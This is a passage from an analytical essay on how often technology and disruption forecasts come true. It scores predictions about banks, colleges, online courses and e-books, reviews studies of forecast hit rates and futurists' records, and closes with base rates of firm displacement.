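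Jenkins's milder scenario was hardly a forecast of disruption, because it roughly continued the existing decline in bank branches. Britain had nearly 18,000 branches around 1990, according to Quartz, and the fall to 9,803 averaged a little over 2 percent a year. Ten more years at that rate would have closed about a fifth of the remaining branches.

Jenkins was wrong about staff. Quartz found in 2019 that employment in the sector had been "fairly stable", though it judged his predictions broadly accurate. Britain had more than a million jobs in finance and insurance in the mid-2020s, about as many as in 2015. In 2019 Jenkins pointed to branch closures as evidence that the Uber moment had come, according to Finextra's *Ex-Barclays Antony Jenkins predicts demise of traditional banking*. By then he had founded a financial technology company, so he had a business reason to think so.

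Branch closures are poor evidence of disruption because a branch is mostly a cost. A customer who switches from the branch to the bank's own app is still a customer, and closing the branch saves the bank rent. Newspapers, by contrast, lost revenue when they lost their classifieds.

In *The Socialization of Finance*, Goldman Sachs securities analysts Terry, Schwartz and Sun (2015) estimated that $4.7 trillion of traditional financial companies' revenue was "at risk for disruption" by newcomers in lending, payments, wealth management and crowdfunding. At a 10 percent profit margin, that was $470 billion of profit. Online companies had taken 10 to 30 percent of the market in shopping and travel, so the analysts assumed 20 percent for finance and concluded that $660 billion of revenue could move online "in time". Twenty percent of $4.7 trillion is $940 billion, so the $660 billion must be based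 on a smaller market or a lower average share.

An addressable market of $4.7 trillion is a poor guide to how much of it newcomers will win. LendingClub, the largest of the new lending sites, made just over $4 billion of loans in 2014, less than 2 percent of the market the analysts thought it could address. The analysts considered the difference between a 0.5 percent share and a 5 percent share unimportant at that early stage. A year earlier, Damodaran had made the opposite mistake with Uber by defining the market too narrowly.

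American banks' profits show no sign of the damage. The banks earned $295.6 billion in 2025, according to the FDIC, which insures their deposits, up from about $164 billion in 2015, a rise of about a third after inflation. FDIC figures put their return on assets at 1.37 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 1.04 percent in 2015, and their domestic deposits at $18.1 trillion in autumn 2025, up from roughly $11 trillion ten years earlier. Profits in the third quarter of 2026 were 7 percent higher than a year before, according to the Turkish news report *ABD'de bankaların net kârı 2026'nın üçüncü çeyreğinde 84,8 milyar dolara geriledi* (Haberler, 2026).

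Higher interest rates explain some of this, and banks might have earned even more without the new competitors. Jenkins correctly predicted that new banks would become well-known brands, as Monzo, Revolut and Starling have in Britain. But these banks took customers in a growing market, and the incumbents kept most of the deposits.

Regulation and funding held the newcomers back. Terry and colleagues thought lending sites had an advantage because they escaped the rules that banks faced after the 2008 financial crisis, though they warned that a change in the rules could alter the balance "dramatically". But operating outside those rules also left the sites without insured deposits, which are a cheap and steady source of money to lend. They had to keep finding investors instead, who could leave when they got nervous. LendingClub bought a bank in 2021, and SoFi, another lender in the Goldman report,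 got a bank charter in 2022.

Trust also mattered, because people will try a new app with a little spending money long before they have their salary paid into it. The 2015 Goldman report cited a survey in which a third of millennials believed they wouldn't need a bank in five years, but nearly all of them still have one.

### Universities

Clayton Christensen applied his theory of disruption to higher education in *The Innovative University* (2011), written with Henry Eyring. According to *Are More Colleges Closing?* (Muehlenbeck and Pineda, 2019), he forecast that half of America's roughly 4,000 colleges and universities would be bankrupt in 10 to 15 years. The 15 years run out at the end of 2026.

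He and others restated the forecast several times, and the details changed.

| Year | What would happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Half of all colleges bankrupt | 2021–2026 |
| 2013 | "Hundreds of universities in bankruptcy" | 2023 |
| 2013, with Michael Horn | The bottom quarter of every tier disappears or merges | 2023–2028 |
| 2017 | Up to 2,000 colleges in danger of bankruptcy | 2027–2032 |

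The second version comes from EDUCAUSE's *Clayton Christensen* and the last from Salon's *The bubble is going to burst for colleges and universities, professor says* (2017). Econlib quotes another version, in which half of private nonprofit colleges would close. That version concerns a much smaller group of colleges and a different event.

Christensen's argument was mainly about price. Colleges had always competed by adding professors and buildings, which raised their costs. He said an online university could cut its prices by 60 percent and still make money, while a 10 percent cut would bankrupt most traditional ones.

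Few colleges have closed. Muehlenbeck and Pineda counted 81 closures of nonprofit colleges between 2010 and 2019, compared with 87 in the 1990s, and found a yearly closure rate of less than half of 1 percent. They wrote for the American Council on Education, which represents the incumbents, but they used mostly government data. Small private colleges have kept closing since then. Even at 20 closures a year, nearly twice the average for 2015 to 2019, 300 nonprofit colleges would have closed from 2011 to 2026, or about 9 percent of the 3,300 that existed at the start.

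The forecast looks better if for-profit colleges are included. The number of degree-granting institutions listed by the Department of Education fell 17 percent, from about 4,700 in 2011–12 to about 3,900 ten years later. But nearly all of that fall was among for-profits, which had been quick to move online and were supposed to benefit from the disruption. Christensen had named the University of Phoenix as a school that could survive a price war, and it lost most of its students in the 2010s. Tighter regulation drove many of the for-profit closures, so those closures give his theory little support.

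Horn, who had made the 2013 forecast with Christensen, defended it in *Will half of all colleges really close in the next decade?* (Horn, 2018). He wrote that "our predictions may be off, but they are directionally correct", and said they were predicting a failure rate that included mergers and bankruptcies as well as closures. He gave three possible totals for measuring that rate, ranging from 2,300 to 7,000 colleges. But he calculated that if closures and mergers rose as much as Moody's expected and stayed at that level for 15 years, they would remove about 13 percent of four-year nonprofit colleges, which is half of his forecast with Christensen and about a quarter of Christensen's own.

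Horn also cited an average discount of 49.9 percent off tuition for new students in 2017–18, and considered anything above 35 percent dangerous. By that measure the typical private college had been in danger for years, yet very few closed. Colleges had raised their official prices along with the discounts, so they had lost much less income than the discounts suggested.

American enrolment fell from about 21 million students in 2010 to about 19 million in the mid-2020s. Online study grew over the same period, and about a quarter of students now take all their courses online, most of them for degrees from established universities. As with banking apps, how people used the service changed more than who provided it.

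### The free online courses

Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford professor, opened his artificial intelligence course to anyone with an internet connection in 2011, and 160,000 people signed up. He then founded Udacity to offer more of these massive open online courses (MOOCs). In 2012 he told Wired that job applicants would be showing off Udacity degrees within ten years, and that within 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education, according to Hack Education's *A Future With Only 10 Universities* (2013). A few months later he told Forbes that it was "pretty obvious that degrees will go away" (reposted by Continuing Ed Update, 2012), which is hard to reconcile with his forecast about Udacity degrees.

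By 2022, Udacity's main credential was the "nanodegree", a certificate for a short vocational course. The best-known degree it had helped to deliver was an online master's in computer science, which Georgia Tech, a public university, awards in its own name. Accenture bought Udacity in 2024.

Most people who enrolled in MOOCs didn't finish them. About 23,000 of the 160,000 people who enrolled in Thrun's first course completed it, or 14 percent. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente reported in Science in 2019 that about 3 percent of participants in Harvard's and MIT's courses completed them in 2017–18. That rate makes the courses look worse than they were, because signing up was free and many people only wanted to look around. Among those who had paid for a certificate, 46 percent finished. But courses that most students don't intend to finish can't replace universities. In late 2013, Thrun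 told Fast Company that Udacity had "a lousy product".

The barriers were visible from the start. Stanford refused to give academic credit to Thrun's 160,000 students. Employers recognize degrees, and American federal student aid goes only to students at accredited institutions, so a newcomer with excellent lectures still lacked much of what students pay for. Universities also offer more than teaching. *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (Past Speaks, 2012), written by a history lecturer, objected at once that young people go to university partly to be around other young people. Horn later added alumni loyalty and the caution of employers and parents to the list of barriers, though he took these as reasons the disruption would be slow.

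MIT Technology Review's *The Crisis in Higher Education* (2012) recalls that correspondence courses had challenged universities a century earlier, raising much the same hopes as online courses. In 1997 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that research universities would not survive another 30 years, a period that ends in 2027.

### Printed books

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, told CNN in October 2010 that the physical book would be gone in five years (Combs, 2010, *Will physical books be gone in five years?*). He meant that digital books would become the dominant form, not that every printed copy would vanish. TechCrunch had explained his use of "dead" this way that summer, in a passage that a forum member copied out (kjk, in *Nicolas Negroponte*). His reason was that printed books "cannot be distributed to enough people", especially in Africa. That is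 a good reason to send e-books to people who have no books, but not a reason for people with a bookshop nearby to switch.

Negroponte had made this prediction before. In May 1995, according to Elon University's archive, a writer for American Printer complained about his claim that print would be dead in five years and hoped to be around in 2000 to hear him repeat it.

In June 2014 the consultancy PwC forecast that British sales of consumer e-books, which exclude textbooks and professional manuals, would grow from £380 million to £1 billion by 2018 and overtake print, according to BBC News' *E-books to outsell print by 2018 says new report*. PwC expected print sales to fall by a third to £912 million, according to The Independent's *E-books to overtake printed books by 2018, report says*. Publishers Weekly reported that PwC expected US consumer print sales to shrink by 6 percent a year to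 $7.95 billion, and consumer books to reach a "tipping point" in 2018.

British publishers sold £251 million of consumer e-books in 2018, according to The Bookseller. PwC's forecast was four times that figure, while a forecast of no change would have been only 1.5 times it. Consumer print sales were about £1.6 billion including exports and at least £980 million without them. PwC may have been nearly right about print if it meant sales within Britain, but e-books weren't close to overtaking print by either measure.

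American e-book sales were about $2 billion in 2018, judging by the share of publishers' online sales in Shelf Awareness' *AAP* (2019). If the "tipping point" meant e-books would outsell print, PwC's forecast was again about four times too high. E-books remained at about 17 percent of adult book sales in 2019, according to Publishers Weekly (2020).

The 2018 British count included self-published books, most of which are digital, along with books from Amazon and digital-only publishers, and they added only £65 million. Fortune (2016) had objected that publishers' figures in earlier British data missed self-published books.

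PwC repeated the 2018 date in its next outlook, arguing that readers would prefer e-books at £2 to £3 to printed bestsellers at £6 to £10, according to VODzilla.co's *Digital growth to drive UK entertainment and media market to £66.6bn*. At the start of 2015, however, European tax rules raised the value-added tax on e-books sold in Britain from 3 percent to 20 percent, while printed books remained untaxed. The tax explains at most a small part of PwC's error, since Britain abolished it in May 2020 and consumer print still brought in £2.1 billion in 2025, compared with about £300 million for e-books, according to Print Business' *Publishing figures prove books retain their appeal*.

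The larger reason was that e-books were better for only some readers. Someone who reads three romances a week values low prices and instant delivery, and by the mid-2010s e-books made up more than half of genre fiction sales, according to WritersServices' *Ebook sales plummet*. PwC's Chris Lederer knew that romance and science fiction were ahead, but expected children's books, nonfiction and books with colour photographs to catch up. People give those books as presents, share them with a child or leave them on a table, and print suits these uses better. As with online groceries, the early users were a poor guide to what everyone else would do.

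Academic publishing did go digital. In Britain, digital formats brought in £2.9 billion of its £3.7 billion revenue in 2025. Much of that comes from journals, which are better for researchers in digital form because researchers search them and read one article at a time.

Tim Waterstone, the founder of Britain's largest bookshop chain, made the best forecast. In March 2014 he said that the e-book share was already declining in America and would do "exactly the same in the UK". As a bookseller, he had obvious reasons to say so, but British e-book sales did fall in each of the four years to 2018.

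E-books have recovered a little since then. The Association of American Publishers' *AAP StatShot Annual Report* puts their 2025 revenue in the United States at $2.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for digital audiobooks. Print had 76.3 percent of consumer book revenue. Digital formats have a larger share of purchases than of revenue because they are cheap. NielsenIQ's *The UK Book Consumer 2025* estimates that e-books and audiobooks together make up about a third of book purchases in Britain.

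### Late or wrong?

Defenders of a failed forecast can nearly always say that it is only early. Testing that claim requires a rule that doesn't depend on how sympathetic the forecast seems. One reasonable rule counts a forecast as right if the predicted level is reached by the stated date, late if it is reached within twice the original period, and wrong if it takes longer. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the last one counts. A new deadline counts as a new forecast and doesn't extend the old one.

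A forecast of disruption is also correct only if the cause it names produced much of the outcome. The number of American 18-year-olds is starting to decline, and Horn expected this to close colleges from 2026. If the decline closes hundreds of them, those closures will be little evidence that online courses disrupted colleges.

While the extra time is running, one can calculate how fast things would have to change:

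required yearly change = (forecast level ÷ current level)^(1 ÷ years left) − 1

A forecast is probably wrong if it now requires change much faster than anything in the record so far. With the extra time, Christensen's forecast runs to 2041. If 9 percent of nonprofit colleges have already closed, 3.9 percent of the rest would have to fail every year to reach half by then, about eight times the highest rate that Muehlenbeck and Pineda reported. Jenkins's forecast runs to 2035. Finance would have to cut more than 7 percent of its jobs a year to halve its staff by then, or 2.4 percent a year to reach his lower figure. Banks could still manage the lower rate by automating more of their work.

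| Forecast | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to half of bank branches gone by 2025 (Jenkins) | About two thirds gone in Britain, by Which?'s count | Right, if too low |
| Financial staff down by 20 to 50% by 2025 (Jenkins) | About level in Britain | Missed, could still be late |
| $660 billion of financial revenue moves online "in time" (Goldman Sachs analysts) | No date to check | Can't be scored |
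| Half of US colleges bankrupt by 2026 (Christensen) | Under 10% of nonprofits closed | Probably wrong |
| Ten universities left in the world by 2062 (Thrun) | More than 20,000 | Not due, almost certainly wrong |
| E-books dominant by 2015 (Negroponte) | Print has 76% of US consumer revenue | Wrong |
| British e-books pass print by 2018 (PwC) | Print about seven times larger in 2025 | Wrong |

For Thrun's forecast to come true, the number of universities had to fall by about 14 percent a year from 2012. It hasn't begun to fall, so it would now have to fall by about 19 percent a year.

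Allowing a forecast twice its original time before counting it as wrong is a convention, and it is strict in some cases. Forrester's forecast that Americans would spend $184 billion online in 2004 came true in 2011, two years after the doubled period ended. Kodak's 1981 study, if read as predicting that digital cameras would replace film cameras within ten years, missed the doubled deadline by one year. Tripling the time would make both forecasts late instead of wrong, but Negroponte's and PwC's would still be wrong.

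## How often technology forecasts come true

When researchers collect technology forecasts by a fixed rule and check all of them, they usually find that between a third and a half came true. In individual sets, the share ranges from 3 to 100 percent. Much of that variation comes from what the forecasters tried to predict and how strictly their forecasts were judged.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

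In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century." Richard Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate all 100. The panel rated about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, and half or fewer in every other field.

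*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives the scoring details. Eight judges used a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 a prediction that might still come true, and 5 one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent met that standard. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated.

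This rule is strict enough that a forecast fails if seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, for an average of 2.125. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit," were too vague to judge consistently.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion supporting the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds between one to five and five to one. Odds of five to one are a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought everything on the main list was likelier than that. If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90 percent chance and 45 happened, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent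 every time. In their defense, they also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### Checking forecasts by the hundred

The largest studies come from the Tauri Group, an American consultancy later renamed Bryce, which began scoring old technology forecasts for the Defense Department around 2011. The group counts a forecast as a success if the event happens within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

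*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon affected accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the study's success rates, which were 38 to 39 percent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. Forecasts from numerical data were the most accurate overall, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Kodak's managers fit this pattern, since they were right about digital cameras but had great trouble predicting the timing.

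That first study had 310 checked forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how Carie Mullins extended it in 2012. The team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055. Forecasts that used numerical trends or had short horizons again did better, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. The team also tried to build a model that used a forecast's method, horizon and subject to predict whether it would succeed, but failed.

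In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) found that long-term forecasts succeeded at about the same rate regardless of length, which complicates the earlier finding about horizons. She scored forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust them. They came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 on technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Her team checked 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts, and 152 of those, or 35 percent, succeeded. The rate was 34 percent for ten-year forecasts, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent for longer ones.

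Forecasts can be less precise at 30 years than at ten and still have the same hit rate, because the allowed error grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast has to land in a six-year window, while a 30-year forecast gets 18 years. If errors grow in proportion to the horizon, the hit rate stays level even though the typical miss in years triples. The earlier study used the same rule but found a hit rate of only 14 percent for long forecasts. The difference may come from the choice of documents, since Open Philanthropy picked reports partly for their analytical rigor.

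The differences between methods look large:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Reports it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and all the verbal trends came from one NASA report. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using experts from the effect of other flaws in RAND's report. Some of that report's forecasts were so unclear that they seemed to describe things that already existed. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

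Four of the five methods in the table beat an uninformed guess, which Mullins estimates would succeed 21 percent of the time, by more than chance would explain. Expert forecasts succeeded less often than the guess, though the difference could be chance. Mullins also concludes that every method beats guessing, but her test could only have shown that a method was worse, and she took the lack of such evidence as proof that it was better. Beating the guess is a low standard, because the imaginary guesser picks a year at random without knowing what the forecast is about.

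Her team couldn't check 326 of the assessable forecasts, mostly for lack of time or good records. The true hit rate is 20 percent if all of those failed and 63 percent if all came true. Neither extreme is likely, but the forecasts the team did check may not be representative, because a forecast about population, which governments count, is easier to check than one about how people will live.

Both Fye and Mullins report that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. This finding covers only events that happened, because the others have no date to compare with the forecast. In the 2018 study, only 236 of the 435 checked forecasts had such a date. Many of the rest were probably for events that still haven't happened, and counting those would raise the share of forecasts that were too early.

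### What exists and what sells

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1990 and 2000, including a think tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, making 637 assessments in all. Kott and Perconti judged overall accuracy "quite high" by several measures.

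Their scoring rule explains some of the difference. They counted a technology as real if any developed country had a tested system, or if anyone was selling it or using it even experimentally, whether or not any army had bought it in quantity. This suits their purpose, since armies often wait for a war before buying, but a digital camera would have passed the same test by 1991, when Kodak sold its first professional models to very few customers. They also gave partial credit and dropped statements that were too vague. They were harsh in one respect, because they turned "X may be available if research goes well" into "X will be available by 2020."

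Predicting which products will sell is a separate problem. In 1986 the marketing professors Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson reviewed about 90 forecasts of fast-growing markets that the American business press had printed in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that roughly half had failed. They blamed forecasters' fascination with the technology, which led them to give too little thought to whether a product was enough of an improvement, at its price, for people to switch. The review covered only forecasts that journalists chose to print, and journalists prefer exciting ones, so the market researchers who made them may have had a better record overall.

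Gartner, the market researcher that overestimated online sales of electronics, publishes the best-known forecasts of this kind. In its yearly "hype cycle" chart, each new technology climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment, and then recovers as people find good uses for it. Gartner also estimates how many years each will take to reach wide use. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the charts for 2000 to 2016 and found that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies on them had moved through the cycle roughly as predicted. Dozens appeared in only one year's chart. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

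Gartner may drop a technology from the chart because it failed, or only because Gartner renamed it or lost interest. These removals make the forecasts hard to check, and anyone who looks only at the current chart will miss many of the failures. The curve is also misleading because it shows every technology recovering.

### Futurists and their scorers

Accuracy scores for professional futurists can depend more on who scores the predictions than on who made them. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published predictions since 1990, has claimed that 86 percent of his were right. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim, citing a Wikipedia list of 147 predictions. By his count, 115 were correct and 12 were "essentially correct," meaning a year or two off. Dan Luu checked the same list in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022) and found an accuracy rate of 7 percent.

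Other scorers gave figures in between. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers judge the predictions for 2009 in one of Kurzweil's books, and they rated a little over 40 percent as true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the figure was about a quarter. Armstrong's method seems the fairest of the three, because the volunteers worked separately and had no stake in the result.

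Luu gives an example of how Kurzweil's forecasts go wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Kurzweil had rounded the gain up and then assumed it would grow. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

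Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid choosing them by their results. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and Patrick Dixon, a British business speaker, at 10 percent. Most of the others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. For contrast, he added people he remembered as good forecasters, including Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and Google, whom he scored at 50 percent, and the economist Bryan Caplan, at 100 percent. He admits that picking them from memory biases the comparison. He thinks the better forecasters succeeded because they knew their subjects deeply and learned from earlier mistakes. This is plausible, but he can't establish it with a sample chosen for its success.

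Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein closer to 35 percent. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, found Asimov's successes the most impressive. In 1964, for instance, Asimov predicted that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books.

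Luu thinks futurists' record is bad, and Karnofsky thinks it is fine. They disagree partly about individual scores, since a generous reader and a strict one can score the same old, loosely worded prediction differently. They also lack an agreed standard. Karnofsky concedes that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one, and that one has to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. Both were also arguing about whether philanthropists should trust forecasts about the distant future, so both came to the question with a view.

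Software may produce more scores. *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (Spicer, January 2025) reported promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method. Collecting the predictions, which took Arb about five weeks of one person's work, is harder to automate. A program would apply the same standard to every forecaster, though someone would still have to choose how strict that standard should be.

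### The Microsoft memo

Luu singled out Microsoft's old leadership, including Nathan Myhrvold, who ran its advanced technology work. Luu thought their timing too vague to score but their vision of the future uncannily accurate. Myhrvold's most famous forecast is *Road Kill on the Information Highway* (Myhrvold 1993), an internal memo of September 8, 1993, that went through the industries he expected high-speed digital networks to disrupt. Microsoft stood to gain from most of these changes, but he was writing for colleagues, so the memo is better evidence of what he believed than a speech would be.

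He argued mainly that a local bank, video shop or newspaper survives because it is nearby, and that a network makes every supplier equally near. He expected local operators of any information-based business to disappear in stages "over the next couple of decades," or by about 2013. Pure information such as software and films would go first, followed by the ordering of physical goods.

| Industry | Forecast in 1993 | Outcome | Direction | Timing |
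|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video rental | "Almost certain to go away" as films go online | Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, and its last company-owned shops closed in 2014 | Right | Right |
| Software shops | Die as software moves over the network | Egghead, the chain he named, closed its shops in 1998 | Right | Right |
| Retail | A "huge effect" on local shops, but not their end | About 6% of sales online in 2013, nearly 18% now | Right | Somewhat early |
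| Banks | Local banks lose their purpose, margins shrink, many leaders fail | Two thirds fewer banks, mostly through mergers, with higher profits | Partly right | No clear date |
| Brokers | Trading floors and human dealers disappear, advice survives | Computers handle nearly all trading, but middlemen still profit | Mostly right | A few years early |
| Newspapers | Lose classifieds and other advertising, but last a long time | Advertising revenue fell 80% from 2000 to 2022 | Right | No clear date |
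| Books | In print for 50 years, in far smaller numbers by the end | Print still has 76% of US consumer book revenue | Right so far | Due in 2043 |
| Telecom equipment | New firms replace nearly all the leaders in 5 to 10 years | Nortel and Lucent are gone, but Ericsson and Nokia still lead | Partly right | Too early |

The newspaper forecast is the best of these, because Myhrvold asked who paid for newspapers, while Gilder and Crichton had thought mainly about how people read them. He wrote that "the big problem with newspapers isn't the news itself" and called classified ads "inherently a database problem." He calculated that if advertisers left, readers would have to pay up to five times as much. This is close to the industry's figures for 2000, when total revenue was between five and six times what readers paid. He got some facts wrong, including his belief that newspaper advertising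 had halved since 1950 after inflation. By the industry's own count, it had more than doubled. He was probably thinking of newspapers' share of all advertising, which had fallen.

The outcome matched the banking forecast, but mainly for a different reason. Myhrvold counted 14,000 American banks, and there are now roughly 4,300. A 1994 law that let banks open branches across state lines contributed much more to the mergers than the internet did, and the surviving banks are the incumbents.

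Myhrvold was also wrong about the order of events. He expected video on demand, games and video calls to be the first popular uses of the network, and he suggested that video on demand would be replacing rental shops by 2000. Text came first because it needs little capacity, so newspapers lost their classified ads years before Blockbuster lost its customers. He also expected ATM, a standard for sending all kinds of data in small packets of fixed size, to take over at every level of telecom equipment, but the internet's simpler technology won.

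His most specific forecasts were the least accurate. He wrote that computer memory would cost $1 to $2 a gigabyte by 2000, but it cost around $1,000, 500 to 1,000 times more. He said he was extending a trend in which memory improved fourfold every 18 months. That trend would have cut the price by a factor of about 650 in seven years, from some $30,000 a gigabyte in 1993 to about $50, so he overestimated the trend and also miscalculated it. He expected a typical desktop computer at the turn of the century to have more than 100 gigabytes of storage, perhaps five times too much. The memo might have a much worse reputation if he had given a year and a percentage for each industry.

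Myhrvold warned that the process would be "far more like the start of an ice age" than an instant calamity, and that a company's chance to change course might pass many years before anyone could see that it was doomed. The second point fits Knight Ridder very well, since its classified revenue was still growing in 1995. The ice age comparison fits the long wait better than the decline that followed, when newspapers' print advertising fell by nearly half between 2004 and 2009.

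He ended with Microsoft's own business, writing that the personal computer industry was "also doomed" because cheap networked devices would displace personal computers as those had displaced mainframes. Smartphones did outsell personal computers within twenty years. Microsoft tried to follow his advice but failed in phones, and wrote off $7.6 billion on the attempt in 2015. The company is still far larger than it was in 1993, because desktop computers remained in use and it found other things to sell.

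The memo is well known because it turned out well, so it can't show how often forecasts come true. Lists of famous blunders have the same problem. Elon University's archive has many predictions about the internet from those years, including the death of print, online shopping and the loss of privacy, but it doesn't mark them right or wrong, so it doesn't provide a hit rate either.

### Why a single hit rate misleads

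| Forecasts | Number checked | Judged by | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Year 2000* (Albright) | 100 | Eight experts | 45% |
| *The Year 2000* (Mullins) | 32 | Consultants | 38% |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead (Fye) | Part of 310 | Consultants | 38–39% |
| Technology, 11 years or more (Fye) | Part of 310 | Consultants | 14% |
| Long-range reports (Mullins) | 435 | Consultants | 35% |
| Kurzweil's list (Diamandis) | 147 | An admirer | 86% |
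| Kurzweil's list (Luu) | 147 | A critic | 7% |

Pooling Albright's 100 forecasts with Mullins's 435 gives a success rate of 37 percent, which depends partly on the documents Open Philanthropy chose, because they supply four fifths of the forecasts. In those documents, 41 percent of forecasts about population came true, compared with 18 percent of forecasts about the economy, so a different mix of subjects could have halved the result with no change in the forecasters' skill.

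Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by predicting that things won't happen. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care, written in 1981 and checked in 2011. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and were right about 13, or 72 percent. Caplan got his perfect score largely by betting against other people's bad predictions. Someone who predicted that none of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would happen would have been right 55 percent of the time, more often than Kahn and Wiener were, but those predictions wouldn't have helped anyone decide in 1967 whether to buy a computer.

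A low hit rate isn't always poor performance either. An investor who picks ten unlikely technologies may do very well if three succeed, while a planner who needs a bridge to hold can't accept three successes in ten. We can't tell whether a rate of 35 percent reflects skill or overconfidence without knowing how likely the events seemed at the time or how confident the forecasters were.

Most of these forecasts are also narrower than forecasts of disruption. Albright's judges gave one of their best ratings to the 1967 forecast of "pervasive business use of computers," which was entirely right but did not identify which companies would lose money. To predict a disruption correctly, a forecaster has to be right about the technology, the customers, the timing and the losers. If 40 percent of forecast technologies arrive roughly on time, and incumbents lose much of their revenue in half of those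 cases, only 20 percent of the disruption forecasts will come true.

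## How often established firms are displaced

An analyst who spots most disruptions in advance can raise mostly false alarms if disruptions are rare. Suppose one industry in ten is disrupted in a given decade, and an analyst flags 80 percent of those industries and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 industries, the analyst flags 8 of the 10 that are disrupted and 18 of the 90 that are not. Of the 26 alarms, 8 are right, or about 31 percent.

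If *p* is the base rate of disruption, *h* is the share of disruptions that the analyst flags, and *f* is the share of other industries that the analyst flags by mistake, then:

share of alarms that are right = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Industries disrupted per decade | Alarms that are right | Disruptions among industries not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
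| 40% | 73% | 14% |

Alarms that are usually false can still be useful, but treating them as certain is worse than ignoring them. With a base rate of 10 percent, an alarm raises the chance of disruption to 31 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to 3 percent. Forecasting with those two probabilities gives a Brier score of about 0.075, where lower is better. Ignoring the analyst and forecasting 10 percent for every industry gives 0.09. Treating every alarm as certain disruption, and every other industry as safe, gives 0.20.

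All of this depends on knowing the base rate of disruption, but no one seems to have counted disruptions across a full set of industries. Researchers have counted several related things, and their results differ a lot.

### Turnover among leading firms

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, has studied how often one of an industry's four largest firms by sales is no longer in the top four after four years. The chance has fallen from over 20 percent to around 10 percent, according to a 2022 article by Bessen quoted by EnterpriseAM. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen 2023) reports that the chance for banks fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s.

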